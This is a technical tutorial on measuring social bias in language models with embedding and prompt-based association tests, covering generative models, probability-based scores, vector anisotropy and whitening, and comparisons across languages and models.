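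- **The layer.** The last and second-to-last are both common, and there is no good evidence that either is best for bias tests in every language.
- **The vector.** The average of the test word's own pieces is a sensible default. Guo and Caliskan say that they used the last piece, while Husse and Spitz list CEAT as using the first, so even a published description may need checking against the code.
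- **The sentences.** The plan should include the templates with their punctuation, or the corpus, the number of sentences per word and the length of text around it.
- **The order of averaging.** Averaging a word's vectors before calculating d usually gives a larger number than averaging many values of d.
- **Words that don't fit.** Dropping names that the tokeniser splits can remove most of a minority group's names while leaving the majority's intact.

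The control test can help with these decisions if the researcher uses it before looking at any social test. One approach is to try several methods on flowers and insects in each language, keep one that works in every language, and apply it unchanged to gender or caste. The results from the other methods belong in an appendix, so that readers can see whether the sign of the effect size depends on the method.

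Counting the vectors the code returns is also a useful check. For "This is Adam.", ELMo should have returned four, one for each word and one for the full stop, but the faulty code would have returned thirteen, one for each character.

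## Adapting the test to generative models

The methods for masked models need changes to work on generative models, because generative models process text from left to right. In "Julia is here", the name gets the same vector as it would on its own, and only the last token's vector can reflect the whole sentence.

Researchers have three ways to run an association test on such a model:

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed |
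|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Sentences with names and attribute words | Vectors, then cosines and d | The model's weights, or an embedding service |
| Continuation probabilities | The opening of a sentence, with a name in it | A probability for each attribute word, then d | The model's score for every attribute word |
| Prompted answers | A request to match names with attribute words | Written answers, then a score from −1 to 1 | Any chat interface |

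Hidden states are the vectors a model computes at each layer. The running example uses the name "Julia", two career words ("office" and "salary") and two family words ("home" and "wedding"). All its numbers are made up.

### Where the word stands in the sentence

Two templates that look interchangeable in English can measure different things in a generative model:

| Vector taken | "Julia is here" | "This is Julia" |
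|---|---|---|
| The name's own | Reflects the name only | Reflects the name after "This is" |
| The last token's | Belongs to "here" | Belongs to "Julia" |
| Average of all tokens | All three vectors can reflect the name | Only one of the three can |

If the researcher uses the name's own vector, extra templates that start with the name add no information. "Julia is here" and "Julia is there" give "Julia" the same vector, so they provide only one measurement.

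If the researcher represents "Julia is here" by the vector for its last token, "here", that vector mainly serves to predict what comes next, which depends only a little on the name. The differences between names will be small, but the effect size d does not depend on their scale, so it could still be large. Adding a full stop to both sentences gives them the same last token, but the vector for the full stop helps to predict how a new sentence begins.

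When the name comes last, averaging the vectors raises the cosines and shrinks the differences between names. In "This is Julia", the vectors for "This" and "is" make up two thirds of the average, and they are identical for every name because the model computes them before it reaches the name.

Translation can also change the position of the test word. "This is Julia" in Hindi is "Yah Julia hai", which ends with the verb. The last token is part of the name in English but part of "hai" in Hindi, so comparing the two languages would also mean comparing two positions. A template such as "Word: Julia" puts the test word last in almost any language.

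### Hidden states

This route keeps the SEAT calculation and changes only the source of the vectors. In the running example, the researcher feeds the model sentences such as "This is Julia", "This is an office" and "This is a wedding" and takes one vector from each. Suppose Julia's cosines are 0.81 with office, 0.79 with salary, 0.83 with home and 0.85 with wedding. Her score is 0.80 − 0.84 = −0.04, which goes into the formula for d with the other names' scores.

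May and colleagues used the last token to represent a sentence in the first GPT in 2019, but there is little evidence that it is the best choice. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the average of all tokens and with the largest value in each dimension. The paper's measure for detecting which fine-tuned versions of a model had become more biased worked best with the average. That measure describes each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 neutral sentences, so the finding may not hold for ordinary cosines between sentence vectors.

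Jeliński and colleagues also ran a baseline they call SEAT, but it scores one group at a time and does not divide by a standard deviation. A baseline value of 0.04 is therefore a difference between average cosines, which could correspond to a small or a very large d. They caution that their method may be less reliable in models whose vectors depend strongly on the prompt and token position.

Effect sizes from hidden states can also be very noisy. *GRADIEND* (2025), a paper on learning features such as gender inside a model, reports bootstrapped results for the six English SEAT gender tests. GPT-2's effect sizes ranged from −0.14 to 0.27, with margins of ±0.39 to ±0.76, so none shows a clear association. For an instruction-tuned LLaMA model, they ranged from 0.21 to 1.45, with smaller margins of ±0.14 to ±0.37.

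*GRADIEND* also gives GPT-2 an absolute average of 0.24, but the absolute values of the six published effect sizes average only 0.11. The paper probably took absolute values within each bootstrap sample, which inflates the average. Both calculations give 0.90 for LLaMA, whose effects are large compared with the noise. The results don't establish that LLaMA is more biased than GPT-2, because GPT-2's vectors are concentrated in a few directions.

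In a multilingual model, the choice of layer also affects how much the result depends on the language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that hidden states in LLaMA2 and BLOOM grew more alike across languages from the early to the middle layers, then less alike in the final layers, where the models shift toward representations specific to each language. If Spanish and English effect sizes differ in the last layer, it is worth checking a middle layer too.

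Researchers can also take vectors from a text-embedding model. Developers often build one by training a generative model further so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, which lets a search tool match them. Cosine similarity suits these vectors better than those taken directly from a generative model. An embedding model also usually returns one vector per text, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a token or a layer.

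*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* used embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families to compare job postings. Postings with competitive, dominant language were closer to male terms than postings with cooperative language, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. However, the paper used chat models for its hiring experiments and warns that they are not the same as the embedding models. The extra training may have changed the associations, so the effect sizes are only indirect evidence about the chat models.

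Very few studies have applied SEAT to the hidden states of multilingual generative models. Jeliński and colleagues used only English sentences, and Husse and Spitz tested BLOOM in English, although it was trained on text in 46 languages. There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that calculates SEAT effect sizes from such a model's hidden states in several languages. Without earlier results for comparison, it is especially important to run the flowers and insects control in every language.

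### Continuation probabilities

A bias test can also use a generative model's predictions directly. *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) gives the model a prompt such as "These words are associated: Julia and" and records how likely each attribute word is to follow. The name always comes before the attribute word, so a model that reads from left to right has already seen the name when it makes its prediction.

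RPAM stands for Relative Probability Association Metric. It is relative because it divides each attribute word's probability by the total for all the attribute words in the test. If z(v, t) is the model's raw score for attribute word v after target t, then:

p(v, t) = exp(z(v, t)) / sum of exp(z(u, t)) over every attribute word u in A and B

s(t) = mean of p(a, t) over A − mean of p(b, t) over B

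These scores then go into the usual formula for d. Here is the running example, with "Ben" added for comparison:

| Next word | Probability after "Julia" | Share | Probability after "Ben" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| office | 0.0003 | 0.15 | 0.0030 | 0.30 |
| salary | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.0010 | 0.10 |
| home | 0.0012 | 0.60 | 0.0050 | 0.50 |
| wedding | 0.0004 | 0.20 | 0.0010 | 0.10 |

Julia's score is 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 and Ben's is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10, so the model associates Julia more strongly with family. The raw probabilities would give Julia −0.0006 and Ben −0.0010, reversing the order only because all four words are more likely after "Ben".

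The division made a large difference when Hodel and colleagues compared GPT-2's scores with people's ratings of how pleasant 399 words are. The correlation was 0.79 with the division and −0.37 without it. The log probability bias score handles a similar problem in masked models by correcting for a prior.

Because the shares add up to 1, a target's score depends only on the total share of one list. If each list has n words and the career words have a total share of P, then s(t) = (2P − 1)/n. For Julia, P is 0.20 and n is 2, which gives −0.30 again. Common words tend to take the largest shares, so a single word can dominate the result, as "home" does here. Repeating the test without the most likely word would show how much the result depends on it.

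Hodel and colleagues tested GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, models released between 2019 and 2023. All ten word tests from 2017 gave positive effect sizes in all three models, the same direction as in people. The best earlier result they cite for GPT-2 corresponds to seven out of ten. RPAM also correlated with people's ratings of how related two words are, at 0.57 for GPT-2, 0.65 for Mistral and 0.78 for Mistral-Instruct. The correlation with people's ratings of how pleasant single words are was about 0.7 in each model.

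Ten out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds because the predicted result is positive in all ten tests, so a faulty method that always returned a positive number would get the same score. The study could have ruled this out by adding pairs of lists with no expected association. Hodel and colleagues also tuned their templates on GPT-2 using human ratings and the same ten sets of words, so the GPT-2 results are not an independent check. The Mistral results are better evidence because they did not tune the templates on those models, although the data were the same.

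They give more weight to the correlations with human ratings, which is reasonable because those depend on how the method ranks individual words. But the correlations also vary with the template. A second template, which first puts the word in the sentence "This is [word]", raised GPT-2's correlation for related words from 0.57 to 0.74 but lowered Mistral-Instruct's correlation for pleasantness from 0.71 to 0.56.

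RPAM and SEAT effect sizes have the same limits and vary by chance to the same extent. However, RPAM standardises differences in probability, while SEAT standardises differences in cosine, so a d of 0.9 does not represent the same strength of association in both tests.

### Attribute words with several tokens

All the evidence for RPAM comes from English. Hodel and colleagues expect extending it to other languages to be relatively straightforward because the method needs only two templates, but even a short template can cause problems. The Spanish word for "and" is "y", which becomes "e" before an "i" sound. "Hijos" (children), one of the family words, therefore can't correctly follow "Julia y", and the model may give it a low probability for purely grammatical reasons. Ending the template with a comma would avoid this.

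Words that the tokeniser splits are a bigger obstacle. A split name causes no difficulty because it is part of the input, but a split attribute word needs a probability for each piece. GPT-2's tokeniser splits only about 5% of the words in the ten tests, but in a language with little training text, a tokeniser could split most of them.

For words split into several pieces, RPAM multiplies the first piece's share by the average probability of the remaining pieces. If the three pieces of a word get 0.30, 0.90 and 0.10, the result is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. Multiplying all three would give 0.027, so averaging hides how unlikely the last piece is. The results also no longer sum to 1, and a list with many split words gets lower values than a list of whole words.

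The first piece of a word may also begin other words. If a tokeniser splits the German "Hochzeit" (wedding) into "Hoch" and "zeit", the probability of "Hoch" includes the probability of "Hochschule" (university) and "Hochhaus" (high-rise). "Hoch" therefore gets too large a share of the probability relative to the other attribute words before the second piece is considered.

A more consistent method would multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in each word, then divide each product by the total for all the attribute words. Words with many tokens would still tend to get small shares, so the two lists should have similar numbers of tokens per word. This version would need its own comparison with human ratings in each language.

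### Prompted association tests

Companies often keep a model's weights and probabilities private, which leaves only its answers. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a growing shift toward prompts and links it to the difficulty of interpreting the internal representations of large models. A widely used version is the LLM Word Association Test, which Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, based on the IAT. The prompt lists attribute words in random order and asks the model to write one of two names after each. For the running example, the score is:

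bias = (family words given to Julia / all words given to Julia) + (career words given to Ben / all words given to Ben) − 1

Suppose the model assigns "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "office" and "salary" to Ben. The score is 2/2 + 2/2 − 1 = 1, the maximum. A score of 0 means no association, and −1 means a complete reversal of the stereotype. If the model assigns "salary" to Julia instead of Ben, the score drops to 2/3 + 1/1 − 1 = 0.67.

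The worked example in the same paper does not match this formula. In the example, Julia receives three of seven wedding-related words and Ben receives six of seven office-related words. The calculation is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29, which divides by the length of each list. The printed formula divides by the number of words each name received and would give 0.35. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the version that uses list lengths.

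Dividing by list length is safer because it gives 0, the sensible answer, when a model assigns every word to Julia. In that case, the printed formula divides by zero for Ben, and a program that treated his fraction as 0 would report −0.5, which looks like a counter-stereotype.

Neither version gives a SEAT effect size. The score isn't divided by a standard deviation, and it records choices instead of degrees of association, so a model that only slightly prefers Ben for "salary" may still write "Ben" every time. It also measures what the model writes, which depends on the prompt's wording, other instructions and refusals.

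Bai and colleagues tested eight chat models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes. They found bias on average, including in GPT-4, which had shown little on standard bias benchmarks. Their supplement makes it possible to see how much the wording of the prompt mattered. The table shows the scores for gender and careers, averaged over 50 runs:

| Model | Main wording | First variation | Second variation |
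|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus show a strong stereotype with every wording. Llama 2 Chat 70B ranges from almost no bias to a strong one depending on the wording, and its three confidence intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

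Instructions can also change the score without changing the model. When Bai and colleagues told GPT-4 to treat people from different groups equally, its average score fell from 0.40 to 0.24. Reasoning before answering can affect the score too. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* compared answers with and without reasoning and found that reasoning selectively reduced implicit social bias.

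Bai and colleagues report in their article that models refused none of the word association tests, but their supplement has blanks where a model refused to respond. All three Llama 2 chat models have blanks for sexuality, for example. If models refuse the most sensitive tests, their average scores cover only the milder ones. Researchers should therefore report the refusal rate for each test and language next to the score.

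### Prompted tests in other languages

These tests have spread to other languages faster than tests on hidden states because they need only a translated prompt and word lists. Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, ran one on GPT-4 in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish. They combined it with a question-answering test and reported more stereotyping overall in Arabic and Spanish than in Chinese and English. But they machine-translated the word lists and used one prompt template. Small changes in wording can move a score by 0.3 or more within English, so differences between the translated prompts could explain some of the gap.

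Grammatical gender can also affect the answers. In one plausible Spanish translation of the career and family lists, only two of the eight family words are feminine ("familia" and "boda"), compared with four of the eight career words ("gestión", "corporación", "oficina" and "carrera"). A model that gave feminine words to Lucía and the rest to Pablo would score 2/8 + 4/8 − 1 = −0.25. Matching by grammar could therefore hide a stereotype about careers.

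Results may be more trustworthy when a test doesn't involve men and women. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) asked seven models to match positive and negative words with "cisgender" or "transgender" in English and Spanish. In most cases the models matched negative words with "transgender" in both languages, although they showed no bias when asked explicitly.

In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) designed a test specifically for Dutch. Straattaal is an urban variety of Dutch with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. The models had to match 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents with names typical of people with or without a migration background. The study used three prompt wordings in two layouts and ran each prompt five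 times.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 |

A low score could mean that a model doesn't know the words. Oldenhof and colleagues therefore first asked the models to paraphrase the Straattaal words and chose the 75 words with the most correct paraphrases. They also checked whether the models linked the names with the expected backgrounds. When they counted only the words each model had paraphrased correctly, scores fell by 0.08 on average but the pattern remained. Similar checks would be useful in any language with less training text than English.

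Naming the language varieties and social groups in the prompt raised the scores by 0.36 on average. Telling a model to answer as a Straattaal speaker lowered them. These effects are large on a scale from −1 to 1, and the models and words stayed the same across prompts.

Oldenhof and colleagues also gave a shorter version of the test to 40 Dutch speakers. The participants' average score was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 completed tests they matched every word in line with the stereotype. This suggests that many noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately, so it is unclear whether the test, though indirect, measures automatic associations as the IAT is meant to. The models' answers varied more from word to word, so the test may not measure the same thing in models as in people. Bai and colleagues also warn against directly comparing the test's scores with human IAT scores.

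Scores from prompting only partly match scores from vectors. Bai and colleagues could not access GPT-4's hidden states, so they calculated WEAT scores from OpenAI's separate embedding models. These scores correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.36 across individual prompts and at 0.72 after averaging over the prompts for each stereotype.

Bai and colleagues could examine the hidden states of Llama 3 8B. For individual prompts, they found almost no significant correlations between the model's answers and its WEAT scores. After averaging by stereotype, the correlation was 0.73 at layer 13 but weak and not significant at layer 32, the last one. The 0.73 is probably too high because it is the best result from 32 layers, but the middle layers in general correlated more strongly than the last. A researcher who tests only the last layer may therefore find less agreement with the model's answers than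 one who tests a middle layer.

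## Checking and correcting the geometry of the vectors

SEAT assumes that two vectors have a high cosine because the words or sentences they represent are similar in meaning, and its scores are reliable only if this is true. In many language models, almost any two vectors have a high cosine because all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, which researchers call anisotropy.

The usual check is the average cosine between random pairs of vectors. It would be near 0 in an isotropic space, where vectors spread evenly in all directions. Ono and colleagues measured it on 2,000 random vectors from each of several English models, including RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT on which XLM-R is based:

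| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.074 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.211 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.068 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.024 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

A cosine of 0.99 between "Julia" and "wedding" would make the two words look nearly identical in word2vec, but in GPT-2 it would be lower than the cosine of a typical random pair.

### How one dimension can decide the cosine

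A large value that all vectors share in one dimension pushes their cosines toward 1. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding a dimension with the value 10 to both gives (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), whose cosine is 100/101, or 0.990. The same change raises the cosine of the opposite vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from −1 to 0.980. For vectors that start with length 1, as these do, all cosines now fall between 0.98 and 1.

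This squeeze alone does not change d. If every vector gets the same extra 10 and the vectors were equally long before, each new cosine is (100 + old cosine)/101, and d is unaffected by adding a constant or changing the scale. High cosines are therefore a warning sign but not proof that d is wrong. They do require precise arithmetic. A common 16-bit number format, bfloat16, has no values between about 0.996 and 1, so a program that stored GPT-2's cosines in it would round away most of the differences between them.

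The large number causes problems when it varies from word to word. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) differ only in the first dimension, yet their cosine is 0.975, lower than the 0.980 for the two opposites.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed in *All Bark and No Bite* that real models behave like this. They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens, removed the dimensions that contributed most to the cosine, and calculated how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining dimensions explained. In word2vec, the remaining dimensions explained 99.8% after one was removed. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained only 23% after three of the 768 were removed. In BERT's second-to-last layer, they explained only 5% after one was removed, so which words count as similar in these GPT-2 and BERT layers depends mostly on a few dimensions.

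Those numbers often vary with full stops and with a token's position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, tokens at the start of a text had an average cosine above 0.99 with each other, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. A template such as "Julia is here" puts the name at the start, so in these layers the name's vector would be nearly the same for every name. The same applies to words given without a template. "This is Julia" avoids the problem by putting the name later in the sentence.

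Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2, the dimensions that dominated the cosine had almost no influence on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. An effect size from GPT-2's raw vectors may therefore depend largely on dimensions that barely affect its predictions.

### Reporting the cosines as well as d

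Printing the raw cosines would expose many of these problems. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, built this into a test with three levels. Here they are for the made-up example with John, Paul, Amy and Lisa:

| Level | What it reports | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The usual effect size | d = 1.77 |
| 2 | A separate effect size for each target group | Men's names lean toward career, women's names slightly toward family |
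| 3 | The association of each group with each attribute set | Men: 0.295 career, 0.245 family. Women: 0.255 career, 0.265 family |

Because d does not depend on the scale of the cosines, the third level can look much less extreme than the first. In GPT-2, the cosines of random pairs have a standard deviation of 0.003, yet Ono and colleagues got an effect size of −0.87 from its raw vectors on the test of instruments and weapons. Anyone who saw only the effect size would report a strong reversed association without knowing how little the cosines in this model vary.

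ML-EAT detects the problem but doesn't correct it, and it doesn't distinguish a harmless constant from a dimension that distorts the result. A simple extra check is to delete the dimension that contributes most to the average cosine and recalculate d. If the sign of d changes, the original result depended on that dimension.

### Whitening, step by step

Whitening rescales the whole space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. Ono and colleagues proposed it as a step before the association test:

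1. Run a large sample of ordinary text through the model and collect the vectors. They used up to 100,000 samples from Wikipedia articles.
2. Calculate the mean vector μ.
3. Calculate the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and how far each pair of dimensions varies together.
4. Calculate the inverse square root of that matrix, Σ^(−1/2). Multiplying by it shrinks directions in which the vectors vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little.
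5. Convert each test vector x into z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ).
6. Calculate d and the p-value from the new vectors in the usual way.

Suppose the sample has a mean of (10, 0) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated. The vectors (12, 1) and (12, −1) have a cosine of 0.986 because their large first components outweigh the difference between their second components. Subtracting the mean gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), and dividing by the standard deviations gives (1, 2) and (1, −2), which have a cosine of −0.6.

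In this example, whitening is the same as standardising each dimension, the correction that Timkey and van Schijndel recommend. When dimensions are correlated, whitening also removes the correlations. Ono and colleagues chose a version called ZCA because it changes the vectors as little as possible, but the choice of version doesn't affect this test. All versions give the same vectors up to a rotation or reflection, which leaves every cosine unchanged.

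The size of the sample used to estimate μ and Σ matters far more. The test words alone are too few, since the career test has only 32 and BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions. With so few points, whitening can make them all equally far apart. Every cosine between two different words then becomes −1/31, every score s(w) becomes 0, and d is undefined. The sample needs many times more vectors than the model has dimensions, and they should come from the same layer and pooling rule as the test vectors.

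### What whitening did to 70 English results

Ono and colleagues ran ten word tests on seven English models. After whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost significance at the 0.05 level and 10 gained it. The table shows effect sizes before and after whitening for five of the tests, with asterisks marking significant results. The last column is a version of RoBERTa trained further with SimCSE, a method that pushes the vectors of different sentences apart.

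| Test | word2vec | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | SimCSE-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects | 1.54* → 1.32* | 0.69* → 1.10* | 0.87* → 1.26* | 0.25 → 1.13* | 1.23* → 1.23* |
| Instruments/weapons | 1.63* → 1.03* | 0.34 → 1.11* | 0.11 → 0.81* | −0.87 → 1.05* | 1.47* → 0.15 |
| European/African American names (16 per group) | 1.31* → 0.78* | 1.19* → 0.31 | 0.32 → 0.51 | 0.94* → −0.33 | 0.86* → 1.07* |
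| Male/female names, career/family | 1.89* → 1.81* | 0.99* → 1.21* | 1.44* → 1.17* | 0.30 → 0.59 | 1.61* → 0.99* |
| Mathematics/arts, male/female | 0.97* → 0.09 | 1.54* → 1.51* | 0.03 → 0.68 | −0.58 → 0.69 | 0.10 → 0.52 |

GPT-2's result for instruments and weapons is the most striking because whitening reversed the direction of the association, which "gaining significance" doesn't convey. Before whitening, the one-sided p-value was 0.9993, which corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.001, so the raw vectors significantly associated weapons with pleasant words.

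Other changes are smaller. In SimCSE's version of BERT, the effect size on the largest race test fell only from 0.50 to 0.32, but that raised its p-value from 0.02 to 0.10, so it counts as one of the 12 losses. The three race tests also share names or attribute words, so the counts of 12 and 10 don't represent 22 independent findings.

Eight of the 12 losses were in race tests. Ono and colleagues say the reason isn't clear, but word frequency is one possible explanation. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) reports that words of similar frequency cluster together in mBERT, and that removing the dominant directions weakens this pattern. If the African American names were rarer in the training text, part of the raw race effect could be a frequency effect that whitening reduces. A test with names matched for frequency would help settle this.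 Until someone runs one, the drop in BERT's effect size from 1.19 to 0.31 is not good evidence that BERT has little racial bias.

The amount of crowding also predicted the changes poorly. Five of GPT-2's ten results gained or lost significance, but so did three of word2vec's, despite its average cosine of 0.059. RoBERTa, with an average cosine of 0.954, had only one such change. A researcher can't tell from the average cosine alone whether to trust d.

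### Is a more isotropic space a truer one?

The control tests give the best reason to think so. Before whitening, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 all failed to show that instruments are more pleasant than weapons. Afterwards all three showed it clearly. Agreement with human ratings points the same way for words, but not always for sentences. The table gives the correlation between the models' cosines and people's ratings on two standard benchmarks, WordSim-353 for words and STS-B for sentences:

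| Model | Words, before → after | Sentences, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.263 → 0.620 | 0.428 → 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.446 → 0.559 | 0.650 → 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.560 → 0.658 | 0.633 → 0.578 |
| word2vec | 0.686 → 0.661 | 0.707 → 0.684 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.536 → 0.532 | 0.845 → 0.811 |

Ono and colleagues consider the losses on sentences small next to the gains on words. That is reasonable for WEAT, which compares words, but SEAT usually compares sentence vectors, so BERT's drop from 0.633 to 0.578 matters more for SEAT.

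Whitening can also hide an association that the test detected without it. In SimCSE-RoBERTa, whitening reduced the effect size for instruments and weapons from 1.47 to 0.15. This loss is evidence against whitening in this model if recovering the same association in GPT-2 counts in its favor.

A more general objection to whitening is that it gives every direction equal weight, including directions where the vectors hardly vary and the variation may be mostly noise. It also works against groupings that may be real. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a space with clear clusters can't be isotropic, and flowers and insects are categories that might form clusters. In the paper's own study of 21 generative models, the two families that best carried skills learned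 in English over to other languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also among the most anisotropic, so anisotropy evidently doesn't stop a model from working well.

But a model can work well even when cosine is a poor measure of similarity between its vectors, so this objection doesn't show that the raw scores are reliable. The evidence supports whitening for GPT-2, where the raw cosines were close to useless, but not for models already trained to give good sentence similarities. For BERT, the answer depends on whether the test uses words or sentences.

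### Geometry differs between languages

In a multilingual model, how closely the vectors crowd together can vary by language. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, 2023) measured average cosines between random Wikipedia sentences in the last layer of three models, including a multilingual S-BERT, which is a version of XLM-R trained further on translated sentences.

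| Model | English | Spanish | Turkish | Arabic | Sundanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| XLM-R | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Multilingual S-BERT | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Crowding in mBERT and S-BERT was generally worse for languages with less training text. XLM-R was extremely crowded in every language, and dimension 588 alone accounted for about 0.89 of its overall average cosine of 0.99.

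The pooling rule affects these figures too. Rajaee and Pilehvar compared individual tokens in mBERT and found averages between 0.24 and 0.27 in all six languages, with no dominant dimension. Hämmerl and colleagues averaged the tokens of each sentence, which tends to cancel what is specific to each token and keep what the tokens share. They also used a different version of mBERT, so pooling may not explain the whole difference. Still, a researcher who plans to use sentence vectors should measure the crowding on those vectors.

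Languages can also occupy separate regions of the vector space. When Hämmerl and colleagues plotted XLM-R's vectors for translated sentences, the English points hardly overlapped with the Arabic or Bengali ones. Researchers must therefore choose whether to whiten all languages together or each one separately.

Suppose the English vectors centre on (10, 5) and the Spanish ones on (10, −5). Their joint mean is (10, 0). Subtracting it removes the 10 but leaves a 5 in every English vector and a −5 in every Spanish one. Whitening then shrinks this leftover, because the second dimension varies a lot across the joint sample. How much remains depends on each language's share of the sample. If a language makes up a share p, its centre can end up as far from the joint mean, in standard deviations along any direction, as:

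√((1 − p)/p)

This value is 1 for a language that makes up half the sample and about 10 for one that makes up 1%. A joint whitening fitted mostly on English could therefore leave Swahili vectors crowded together. Equal samples reduce the problem but don't remove it, because the directions in which vectors vary most may also differ between languages.

Rajaee and Pilehvar tested a closely related choice on mBERT. Their method divides the vectors into clusters and removes the 12 most dominant directions from each. They fitted it either on the language being tested or on English, and compared the cosines with human ratings of sentence similarity:

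| Sentence pairs | No correction | Fitted on the same language | Fitted on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 51.8 | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| Spanish | 64.2 | 70.9 | 65.7 |

The figures are correlations multiplied by 100. The English correction raised the Arabic score by 1 point of a possible 12.5. It helped more when the task compared sentences in different languages, raising the Spanish–English score from 31.3 to 43.8, while separate corrections raised it to 46.2. Rajaee and Pilehvar take this as a sign that the dominant directions hold similar information across languages. Separate corrections are the better default for SEAT because a run usually uses only one language, and the English correction achieved very little in that setting.

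Hämmerl and colleagues tested whitening on multilingual models. They measured how often the closest English sentence to a foreign one was its translation. Whitening raised this accuracy from 50% to 70% in XLM-R, from 38% to 45% in mBERT and from 85% to 87% in S-BERT. On ratings of sentence similarity across languages, XLM-R improved on all four sets of sentences, mBERT improved on three and got worse on the Turkish-English set, and S-BERT got slightly worse on all four. This matches the English results, in which whitening helped the model with the most crowded vectors most and did little for models trained on sentence similarity. But these are similarity tasks, and Ono and colleagues tested only English models with word-level WEAT, so neither group measured how whitening changes a SEAT effect size in Arabic or Swahili.

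### Newer generative models

Holmström and colleagues give a reason for extra care with newer models. They used ten languages to compare four measures of how similarly a model represents different languages, and got conflicting results. XGLM, a multilingual model, and OPT, a mostly English one, both scored 0.03 on a measure that keeps only the directions with the most variation. On a measure based on whether a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages, XGLM scored 0.44 and OPT 0.15. The neighbour measure correlated much more strongly with how well skills transferred between languages (a rank correlation of 0.90, against 0.52).

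The disagreement came from the geometry of the vectors. In Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, two directions held 98% of the variation at the layer where the first measure peaked, even in models with thousands of dimensions. Classifiers trained on those two directions identified the language of a text no better than chance, while classifiers trained on the remaining directions were right 96% to 99% of the time.

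Whitening stretches those remaining directions, so in a sample that mixes languages, it could make the language of a sentence affect the cosine more. This is an inference from the geometry, since Holmström and colleagues did not test whitening or bias, but it is another reason to fit the correction within each language.

Correcting each language separately requires comparable samples, or differences between the reference texts will affect the comparison. Translated sentences are ideal, but the set that Holmström and colleagues used has only 1,012 sentences per language. The larger XLM-R has 1,024 dimensions, so one vector per sentence isn't enough to estimate the covariance matrix. For a language with little text, standardising each dimension is safer than full whitening because it requires only a mean and a standard deviation per dimension.

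Ono and colleagues recommend reporting corrected scores alongside the raw ones. In a multilingual study, that means reporting the raw and corrected d for every language, along with the average cosine between random sentences and the raw and corrected results of the flowers and insects control. If whitening restores the control's expected effect in Spanish but removes it in Swahili, researchers should not use the whitened Swahili score for gender, even if whitening worked well in English.

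## Comparing effect sizes across languages and models

Suppose a multilingual model gives an effect size of 0.9 for gender and careers in one language and 0.1 in another. The model may be less biased in the second language, but the gap could also come from chance alone, a poor word list, a tokeniser that breaks up the words, or poor model performance in one of the languages.

### Is the gap larger than chance?

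Suppose two tests give effect sizes (d) of 0.9 and 0.1. With eight names per group, each d varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the two results are independent, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, so a gap of 0.8 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.26. The gap is not significant, even though 0.9 is significant on its own and 0.1 is not. With 25 words per group, the same gap has a p-value of about 0.05.

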